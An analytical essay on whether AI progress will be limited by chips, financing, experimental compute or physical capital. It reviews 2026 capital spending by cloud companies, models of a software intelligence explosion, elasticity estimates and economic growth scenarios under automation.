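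Edelman and Ho's forecast does better, but the slowdown they expected did not come in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025 and faster growth than the 2.2-fold Edelman and Ho started from. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Third-quarter capital spending by the four companies in Fitzgerald's count was 84% higher than a year before.

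These companies raised their spending plans for 2026 by about $80 billion between January and July, while much of what they had ordered in 2025 was still under construction. So they were not waiting to see what each round of hardware earned before ordering the next. One reason is that customers were already queuing for the hardware in use, which gave the companies evidence of demand before the next site was finished.

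Building times also limited the planned spending. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late delivering capacity to it. The cut is small compared with the total of $170 billion, but Microsoft had the money and could not spend it on schedule.

One year is too short to reject the forecast, partly because the leading developers could still take capacity from everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Long lead times for fabs and power plants could therefore slow the industry as a whole several years before they slow the leading developers.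 The fall in sales growth from sixfold to 2.5-fold might be the start of such a slowdown, but one would also expect it after any boom that started from very little.

### How long the money can last

To commit money years in advance, companies must have it or borrow it. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the five cloud companies' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year, while the cash their businesses generate was growing by about 23%. On those trends, spending would exceed the cash generated in the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter.

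The forecast was about right. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in that quarter. A year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over, so the four companies together were about $27 billion short.

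According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), the four companies lost $900 billion of market value in one day after publishing these results, more than half of it at Alphabet. Slowing growth in Google's search revenue was part of the reason, so not all of the fall was a reaction to AI spending.

All these companies remain profitable because their accounts spread the cost of a data center over the years it is in use. They can also borrow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* puts the five cloud companies' bond sales in the first nine months of 2026 at $218 billion. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected spending of $770 billion for 2026, so the increase would be about 50% if both figures cover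 the same companies.

AI developers have much less cash than the cloud companies, but lenders have been willing to finance their hardware too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt financing for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $15 billion was to build five data centers. The other $34.5 billion was for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, and lenders provide it in about 16 instalments as the racks arrive. They therefore have little money in hardware that does not yet exist, which reduces how much they could lose if a forecast is wrong.

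Guarantees from other companies made much of the debt possible. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but required 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only part of that difference, because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

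Because of these deals, Epoch thinks finance will not be the immediate limit on leading developers. An article in The Information reports the opposite view, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. The article covers a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI computing. Such companies must borrow before they can build, and without a partner like Broadcom or Google they presumably pay rates closer to 8.5%. Epoch may be too optimistic even about Anthropic, because lenders made those commitments before the share prices fell in October.

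Over a longer period, the size of the world economy limits AI capital spending. This spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it keeps growing by 70% a year and world output grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, it will reach a tenth of world output in about five years. It cannot go far beyond that unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

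But computing power would keep growing after spending levelled off. Suppose that spending on chips becomes flat after a period of 2.5-fold growth, that a dollar still buys 49% more performance each year, and that nobody scraps old chips. The stock of computing power would still grow by 89% in the first year and 70% in the second. If performance per dollar improves by only 30% a year, which is closer to the long-run average, the stock would grow by 78% and then 57%.

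In a less drastic case, lenders lose patience and spending growth falls back to 23% a year, the rate at which the cloud companies' cash has been growing. The computing power sold would then grow by 1.23 × 1.49, or about 1.8-fold a year, and double every 14 months. Computing power would still double nearly three times as fast as Britain's railway capital did during its fastest twenty years.

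## How far AI can improve on a fixed stock of chips

A developer that could not get any new chips could still improve its software. It might find a training method that gives the same result with half the computation, or a way to run the same model on half as many chips. Such a change takes effect as soon as the developer copies the new code to its machines.

If AI systems did this research themselves, better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would then improve the software further. A software intelligence explosion would occur if this loop kept accelerating without any new chips. The years it takes to build data centers and fabs would then not slow this part of growth.

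### When the loop speeds up

More researchers make faster progress, but each improvement also tends to make the next one harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put both effects into one equation:

increase in A per year = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is software efficiency, or how much AI a given amount of compute provides. F is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate more of each other's work. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last.

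Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort. The loop then accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1, which means that each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles software efficiency. The return to research is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research, and it equals λ ÷ (1 − φ).

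The table shows one run with a return of 1.5 and one with a return of 0.75. In both, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Software efficiency (start = 1) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 18 | 187 |
| Return of 0.75 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 8.5 |

With a return of 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 21% less time than the one before. In the equation, efficiency becomes infinite shortly before the end of the fifth year, so it must reach some limit that the equation leaves out before then. With a return of 0.75, each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before, but software keeps improving.

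The two runs are still close after two years, about the time it takes to build a data center, but they differ enormously over the four or five years it takes to build a new fab. Someone watching only the first two years could therefore easily mistake one for the other.

### How fast software has improved

Researchers estimate the return by dividing the growth in the logarithm of software efficiency by the growth in the logarithm of research input. If efficiency and input both tripled every year, the return would be 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) lists published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. Two studies from the research organisation Forethought give a range of 1 to 4 and a central value of 1.2. The estimates fall on both sides of 1 partly because nobody knows precisely how fast software efficiency grows.

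Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this growth by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. To separate the effect of better software from that of more training compute, they compared large and small models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so the comparison shows the effect of extra compute alone. They attributed the rest of the progress in the industry's best models to better software.

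Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. The range is this wide because the estimated benefit of extra compute differs across the three model families. The Llama 3.1 models gained less from it than the earlier models did, so the method attributes more of the industry's progress to software. Efficiency grew 20-fold a year based on the Llama 3.1 figures, compared with four- or fivefold based on the others. Each family has only four models. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

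Their scale can also be used to estimate roughly how much progress would remain if training compute were fixed. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better software alone would have added about 0.3 points a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). So progress might continue at a little over half its usual speed if software research kept its pace without more chips.

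Tadepalli combines four other estimates of efficiency growth and compares them with staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT's release. The table shows the return each estimate would imply, with the central figure from Ho and colleagues added.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models with a given science-test score, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
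| Training compute for language models, 2012–23 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Compute for classifying images | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–23 | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 6-fold | 2.1 |

Tadepalli gives half the weight to the estimate from prices, because the number of AI researchers the chips can support depends on how efficiently the models run. The combined estimate of the return is 1.07. Several of the efficiency estimates go back to 2012, however, while the staff figures start in late 2022. A result this close to 1 doesn't show whether the loop would speed up or fade.

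### Did past gains depend on more chips?

The very low estimate of 1.1-fold a year is based on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), for which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained older and newer kinds of language model at small sizes. Before 2017, good language models were usually LSTMs, networks that read text one step at a time. Researchers then switched to the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models. Together, the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested made small training runs only 7.9 times more efficient. But the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew as the runs got bigger.

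They extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and reconstructed a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. A factor of only 2.6 came from changes that help equally at every scale. The remaining factor of about 1,300, or 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes that help more in larger runs: the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

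The Transformer shows why this matters for a fixed stock of chips. On their figures, it was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM with the compute of 2017, and at least 352 times as efficient with the compute of 2023. Developers got this increase by training the same kind of model on more chips, without inventing anything new. If training runs had stayed at their 2017 size, the advantage would have stayed at about 77 times. Some measured software progress therefore comes from having more chips, and it would stop if the number of chips stopped growing.

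A serious weakness of this evidence is that the 3,360-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent much less time learning to train large LSTMs than large Transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted equations to historical results and found that changes in how performance improves with scale had contributed very little to progress. But bigger training runs and better methods arrived together in the historical record, which makes their effects hard to separate. Controlled experiments avoid that problem, so the small size of these is not a good enough reason to dismiss them.

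*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs. The paper calls the evidence conclusive, which seems too strong given the extrapolation. But it offers another explanation, that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they knew bigger computers were coming. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

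Progress at small scale has been fast. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This is hard to reconcile with the view that software gains always need ever larger training runs. But the people who found these improvements had more compute for experiments every year, so the speedup does not show that research could progress without more chips.

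### Research also needs experiments

A fixed stock of chips could slow AI research even if every improvement worked equally well at all scales, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If better software let a developer run a thousand times as many AI researchers, they would all have to share the same chips for their experiments.

The main reply to this objection, which Whitfill and Wu set out, is that extra thinking can replace some experiments. With more time to think, researchers can design experiments more carefully, drop the ideas least likely to work, and answer some questions with small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. Tom Davidson, a co-author of both Forethought studies, has summarized the debate over this objection.

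How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and cognitive labour, the work of human or AI researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, the loop can accelerate whenever the return to research is above 1. If it is below 1, fixed experimental compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. The loop could then keep accelerating only if φ were above 1, but in that case even a constant number of human researchers would be enough to start an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

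Suppose that, in the run with a return of 1.5, compute for experiments is fixed and has the same weight as labour, and the elasticity is 0.5. Efficiency then reaches 2.9 after two years and 6.2 after four, instead of 187. That is less than in the run with a return of 0.75 and no limit on experiments. At an elasticity of 0, extra AI researchers would add nothing, but efficiency would still reach 4.3 after four years because the original research effort would continue.

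### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. When compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee. If the two have to go together, the ratio will hardly change. The equation for this is

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

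where σ is the elasticity. They estimated it from 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

A second version of the calculation gave the opposite answer. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the company's leading models, so research depends on how many such experiments the company can afford. Compute got cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If researchers could have replaced these experiments, the companies should have shifted their spending towards researchers, but the share going to wages fell. The estimated elasticity was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in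 this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

If only raw compute mattered, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, which is one reason to prefer the second version. But the data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the companies used for research. They took a press report that OpenAI had spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The second version is meant to measure how companies adjust the number of experiments, but this assumption means that number never changes in the data. The second version also has training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why it appears to account for 98% of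 the variation.

The ratio is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. A wrong ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant over the decade, but both elasticities could be wrong if experiments took a growing share.

The finding that compute and labour are good substitutes also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, their estimate of the elasticity of substitution fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but by their own condition an elasticity below 1 nearly rules out an explosion. Research effort could still grow a lot, because 0.89 is close to 1. If compute and labour have equal weights, the ceiling on research effort is more than 300 times its starting level. Acceleration would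 still be harder than with good substitutes, because at an elasticity of exactly 1 and equal weights the return to research would have to exceed 2.

Better records would help with these problems, but they could not show directly what will happen when AI does the research. The companies were making choices about human employees when AI did little research. A sudden thousandfold increase in AI researchers, with no more chips for experiments, is far outside that experience.

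### More researchers and more tasks

The discussion so far has treated AI researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Likewise, a million copies of a weak AI model may be unable to replace one good researcher.

Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, that also counts as efficiency.

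A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks. Each has its own return, and both returns must be above 1:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research input

capability return = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth of research input]

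In this model, σ is the elasticity between different research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The efficiency return is the 1.07 given earlier.

The capability return relies on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining research work. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

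The 60% figure is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including all tasks over one hour lowers the figure to about 30%, but the capability return would still be about 1.4. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, and it had the lower return in 80% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations.

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are rough ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Results depended mostly on how fast efficiency was growing. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

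The model also leaves out the objection about experiments. It includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, and Tadepalli says it cannot show whether a shortage of compute for experiments or training would prevent an explosion. The 49% is therefore best read as assuming enough compute for both. An alternative measure in the paper's appendix counts experimental compute as part of research input. By that measure, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, which would lower the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.8.

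### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the AI systems already in use contribute enough to research to accelerate progress with no growth in compute or human researchers. Even complete automation of research would not guarantee acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI improved.

They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also assume a return to research of 1, since both efficiency and research input seem to have roughly tripled each year. Those 4.5 points must then double research effort for progress to sustain itself, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

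To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, although the loops seem to be getting stronger.

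The true figure could be well below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and faster staff do not speed up experiments by the same amount. If human work has a weight of one third in research, a fourfold gain in productivity adds only about 3% per point to research effort.

But 9% is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research input may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would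 raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable as a best guess, but modest changes to these estimates would reverse it.

Even if the loop crossed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief, because AI could improve some parts of the work much more than others. Suppose two necessary steps in training each take half the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost zero, training becomes about twice as efficient, and further work on that step can save very little more. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50% of its top speed, using the chip better can at most double the program's speed.

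METR found something similar when it tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they spent a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general.

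### What would tell the cases apart

A sudden acceleration in AI progress would not by itself show that AI was causing it. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations that had no doubling. In the real data, progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024. Coding agents had contributed little to AI research by then, so they probably did not cause the acceleration.

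A period when AI labour grows much faster than compute for experiments would be more informative. OpenAI's rapid expansion of coding agents comes close to such a test. If the company's software efficiency improves much faster than before, AI labour is probably replacing experiments. If efficiency keeps growing at the old rate, one likely explanation is a shortage of experiments. To tell which is happening, outsiders would need to know how quickly efficiency is growing and how much the company spends on staff, agents and experiments.

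Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could also give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, though less so with AI labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would help very little but doubling both would help a lot, researchers and compute are strong complements.

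To test whether software progress depends on scale, developers could apply each year's best methods to training runs of several fixed sizes. If efficiency kept improving as fast in the small runs as in the large ones, a fixed stock of chips would not by itself stop progress. If the small runs stopped improving while the large ones continued, software progress would slow whenever growth in the supply of chips slowed. The time it takes to build fabs and data centers would then limit software as well as hardware.

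## How far more AI labour raises output when other capital is fixed

In most of the economy, outside AI research, copies of a model that design drugs, plan deliveries or keep a firm's accounts work alongside laboratories, vehicles, warehouses and manual workers. More chips or better software can multiply the copies within a year or two, while the equipment around them hardly changes. How much output then rises depends on how well the extra copies can substitute for more equipment and manual workers.

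Suppose cognitive labour, meaning work a person could do at a computer, earns 35% of national income. (Jones and Tonetti use a third, because they assume cognitive labour earns half of all labour income.) Physical capital earns another 35%, and manual and face-to-face work earns the remaining 30%. Suppose AI then makes cognitive labour ten times as plentiful while everything else stays fixed.

If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and everything else is 1, output rises by a factor of 10^0.35, or 2.2. If the elasticity is 0.5, the CES formula gives

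output = 1 ÷ (0.65 + 0.35 ÷ 10) = 1.46 times the old level

Adding copies shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so output can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.65, or 1.54 times the old level.

| Elasticity | 10 times the cognitive labour | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| 0.75 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 5.0 | no limit |

Nobody has measured this particular elasticity. The nearest evidence concerns capital and labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, citing a review of many studies that argues for that figure, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite another review with a range of 0.45 to 0.87. A computer chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. A falling share for something that is becoming plentiful also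 suggests an elasticity below 1. The result could differ for AI if it keeps taking on new kinds of work, which computers have done only slowly.

The ceiling of 1.54 also assumes that people whose cognitive work AI takes over do no other work. If they all moved into manual work and were worth as much there as before, the ceiling would be about 2.0. But retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, and it doesn't add physical capital such as factories.

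### Letting capital catch up

Capital eventually grows in response to higher output. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, people invest a constant share of output each year, and a constant fraction of the capital wears out. If AI raises output 2.2-fold, the same share pays for 2.2 times as much new capital. The capital stock then grows faster than its old trend until it returns to its usual ratio to output.

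To find where this ends, measure output Y and capital K relative to their old trends. At an elasticity of 1,

Y = 10^0.35 × K^0.35

Once capital has caught up, K equals Y. Substituting Y for K gives Y^0.65 = 10^0.35, so Y = 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.65), or about 3.5, compared with 2.2 before capital caught up.

The speed depends on how much new capital the economy normally needs. Jones and Tonetti assume that investment is 20% of output and that capital is worth 2.5 years of output, so yearly investment is 8% of the capital stock. Of that, 5% replaces worn-out capital and 3% keeps up with trend growth. If output is above its trend relative to capital, investment is too, and

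growth of K relative to trend = 0.08 × (Y ÷ K − 1)

Now let x be the ratio of capital to output, divided by its normal value. Because Y grows only 0.35 times as fast as K, x grows 0.65 times as fast as K. Therefore

change in x per year = 0.65 × 0.08 × (1 − x) = 0.052 × (1 − x)

The shortfall, 1 − x, shrinks by 5.2% a year, so its half-life is ln 2 ÷ 0.052, or 13 years. Output closes its gap a little faster at first, because extra capital adds most to output when capital is scarcest. Output rises halfway from 2.2 to 3.5 in just under 12 years.

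This part of the gain is gradual because capital takes time to accumulate. Capital catching up adds about 2.2 percentage points to yearly growth in the first decade, 1 point in the second and half a point in the third, which are rates like those of the industrial era. But output rises to 2.2 times its original level before any new plant is built. If the tenfold increase in cognitive labour took ten years to arrive, that rise alone would add more than 8% a year.

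Capital matters more when the elasticity of substitution is lower. Suppose it is 0.5 between cognitive labour and the other inputs, and 1 between capital and manual labour. Output then rises to 1.46 times its old level if capital is fixed, and to 2.1 times once capital catches up. Near the end of that adjustment, the remaining gap halves about every 17 years. Even with unlimited copies, output could not exceed 2.5 times its old level, because manual labour would still be fixed.

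### Investing more and building faster

The table shows output for three investment rates, again with an elasticity of 1. In each case, investment was 20% of output before AI arrived.

| Share of output invested | At once | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

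Investing more raises the level that output approaches, so output passes every lower level sooner. The half-life stays at 13 years because it depends on wear, trend growth and capital's share of income. With an investment rate of 30%, output closes half of the original gap in 5 years instead of 12. A rate of 40% is high, but Erdil and Besiroglu note that some East Asian countries have saved that much.

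AI would give people a reason to invest more by raising the return on capital. In the example, the yearly return, before subtracting wear, rises from 14% to 31%. Trammell and Korinek add that people who live mainly on income from capital tend to save more than people who live on wages, so a shift of income towards capital could raise saving. But *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes the risk that automation could shrink wages, which help finance investment today, before capital and AI earn enough to pay for their own expansion.

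Construction time matters surprisingly little here. Solow's model has no construction delay, so its 13 years come entirely from limited annual investment. If every project also took two years to build, capital would stay on its old path for two years, and output would reach the halfway point after about 15 years instead of 12. Cheaper building would help much more than faster building. If AI halved the cost of plant, 20% of output would buy what 40% buys now, and the bottom row of the table would apply. Producing more can also make up for delay, as *The AI industrial explosion*, a LessWrong post, argues for sectors with long lead times.

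### Weak links

The ceiling of 1.54 is one case of a general rule. Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks with an income share s, while nothing else changes:

output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)) times the old level

Software makes up about 2% of US output, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Cognitive work makes up a third of output, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output by 50% at the same elasticity, or by 18% at the preferred elasticity of 0.3. The gains are limited by the tasks that remain scarce, which Jones calls weak links.

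The gain in output depends heavily on how fast machines take over those tasks. In a second exercise, Jones and Tonetti assume that automation speeds up research, which then produces more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

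In this exercise the scarce tasks are the ones people do. Capital accumulates much as in Solow's model, with no construction delay, so the slow growth in the first case doesn't show that factories take too long to build. The measurements behind the exercise are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when. If automation had gone half as fast as estimated, the lower bound on how much faster machines than workers improved in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

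Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model leaves out digital labour that accumulates by its own rule. The criticism is fair, because the number of copies can grow much faster than ordinary capital. But output still has a ceiling, and in the example, at an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite supply of digital office workers raises it by only 54%. Digital labour can raise output beyond that limit only if it also takes over the scarce tasks, or helps someone build machines that do.

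In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects this, with automation arriving early enough for growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. The post gives 13% as the fastest growth Jones and Tonetti consider for that year, but the figure in their March version is nearly 10%. Either way, the dispute is mainly about when machines can do the remaining work, and the elasticity matters less once they can.

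### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year. They consider AI that can replace people in nearly every job, including manual ones. Investment can then increase both capital and labour, so no large input stays fixed. Higher output allows more investment in both, which raises output further, instead of a single jump in output that capital has to catch up with.

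In their simplest model, labour earns 70% of income and technology does not improve. Growth passes 30% if a digital worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. They estimate the cost at $15,000, based on chip prices and a guess at how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, saving 20% of output is just enough for growth to pass 30%.

But that price covers only computing. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs about $100,000, but they leave robots out of their calculation. If every digital worker needed one, their formula would give growth of about 7% a year, or 11% if half of them did. These figures show how strongly the result depends on physical equipment, but they are not forecasts, because robots may become much cheaper with mass production.

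Erdil and Besiroglu also test the objection that investment takes time. When the typical delay is as long as the time scale on which the economy would otherwise grow, growth falls to about 60% of its undelayed rate. For an economy that would have grown by 30% a year, that means a delay of a little over three years and growth of about 19%. With a two-year delay, growth would be 21%. They conclude that delays matter less than the other uncertainties in the calculation. By their own definition, however, such a delay would prevent explosive growth, although output would still double in about four years.

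They also point to China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year while catching up with richer countries. This is some evidence that physical capital can be built quickly, but China could buy advanced machines abroad, while the world as a whole has to make its own.

The survey by Trammell and Korinek connects these cases through the share of inputs that investment can increase. At an elasticity of 1, with a fixed population,

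long-run growth = TFP growth ÷ (1 − share of inputs that investment can increase)

TFP in US private business has grown by 1.2% a year since 1950. At that rate, long-run growth is 1.8% a year if investment can increase only capital, which earns 35% of income. If investment can also increase cognitive labour, the two together earn 70% of income and growth is 4%. If it can increase everything except land and other natural resources, which earn 5% of income, growth is 24%. Automating all office work would therefore roughly double the growth rate, and automating manual work as well would then multiply it by six.

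Higher output might also fund more research and raise TFP growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would then keep accelerating if at least 68% of inputs could be increased through investment. The example's 70% is barely above that threshold, so a small error in the estimated return to research could reverse the result. An elasticity below 1 would also reverse it, because fixed manual labour would increasingly limit output.

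Capital accumulation can cause explosive growth as well as delay it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models firms that use data to automate more tasks. More data or more capital alone produces only finite growth, but the two together produce runaway growth, because extra capital generates data that makes the next machines more useful.

Other recent estimates are spread widely:

| Estimate | Effect on growth |
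|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | less than half a point a year by 2030 |
| RAND, if the economy embraces AI agents | 3.8 points a year, 2025–45 |
| Wachter and Wachter | 5 to 58 points in total by 2030 |

The first comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute that also contains a substantial and an extreme scenario. The second comes from a growth model by the research organisation RAND, which presents its scenarios as illustrations. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work backwards from the amount companies are investing in AI. Their figures show what would justify that investment, but investors can be wrong.

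### Where new plant matters most

Jones and Tonetti's sector data give a rough idea of how much more existing plant could produce. The last column assumes an elasticity of 0.5, fixed capital and unlimited labour of every kind, including robots for manual work.

| US sector | Capital's share of income | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|
| Retail trade | 20% | 5.0 times |
| Private business as a whole | 35% | 2.9 times |
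| Computers and electronics | 41% | 2.4 times |
| Motor vehicles | 43% | 2.3 times |
| Software and other publishing | 47% | 2.1 times |
| Agriculture | 57% | 1.8 times |

Two of these ceilings are misleading. Software looks as capital-intensive as car making because national accounts count software itself as capital. Publishers can copy software, so the industry's real ceiling is much higher. The ceiling for retail is too high, because shops can't sell five times as many goods unless somebody makes them.

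More AI labour can raise output most in software, analysis and design, which need little new equipment or buildings beyond the computers that run the AI. An engineering firm could produce ten times as many designs from the same offices. In housing, AI labour can add much less, because new plans provide no homes until builders put them up, and nearly all the housing people will use next year already exists. Similarly, a better power station design adds no electricity until the station is built. Car makers fall in between, because better planning can get more vehicles from an existing production line before they need another.

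Expanding all this plant would be expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock in 2019 at about $70 trillion, or nearly $390,000 for each employed person. Annual output was about $20 trillion. If the country invested a fifth of that each year, doubling the stock would take more than 17 years, even if nothing wore out.

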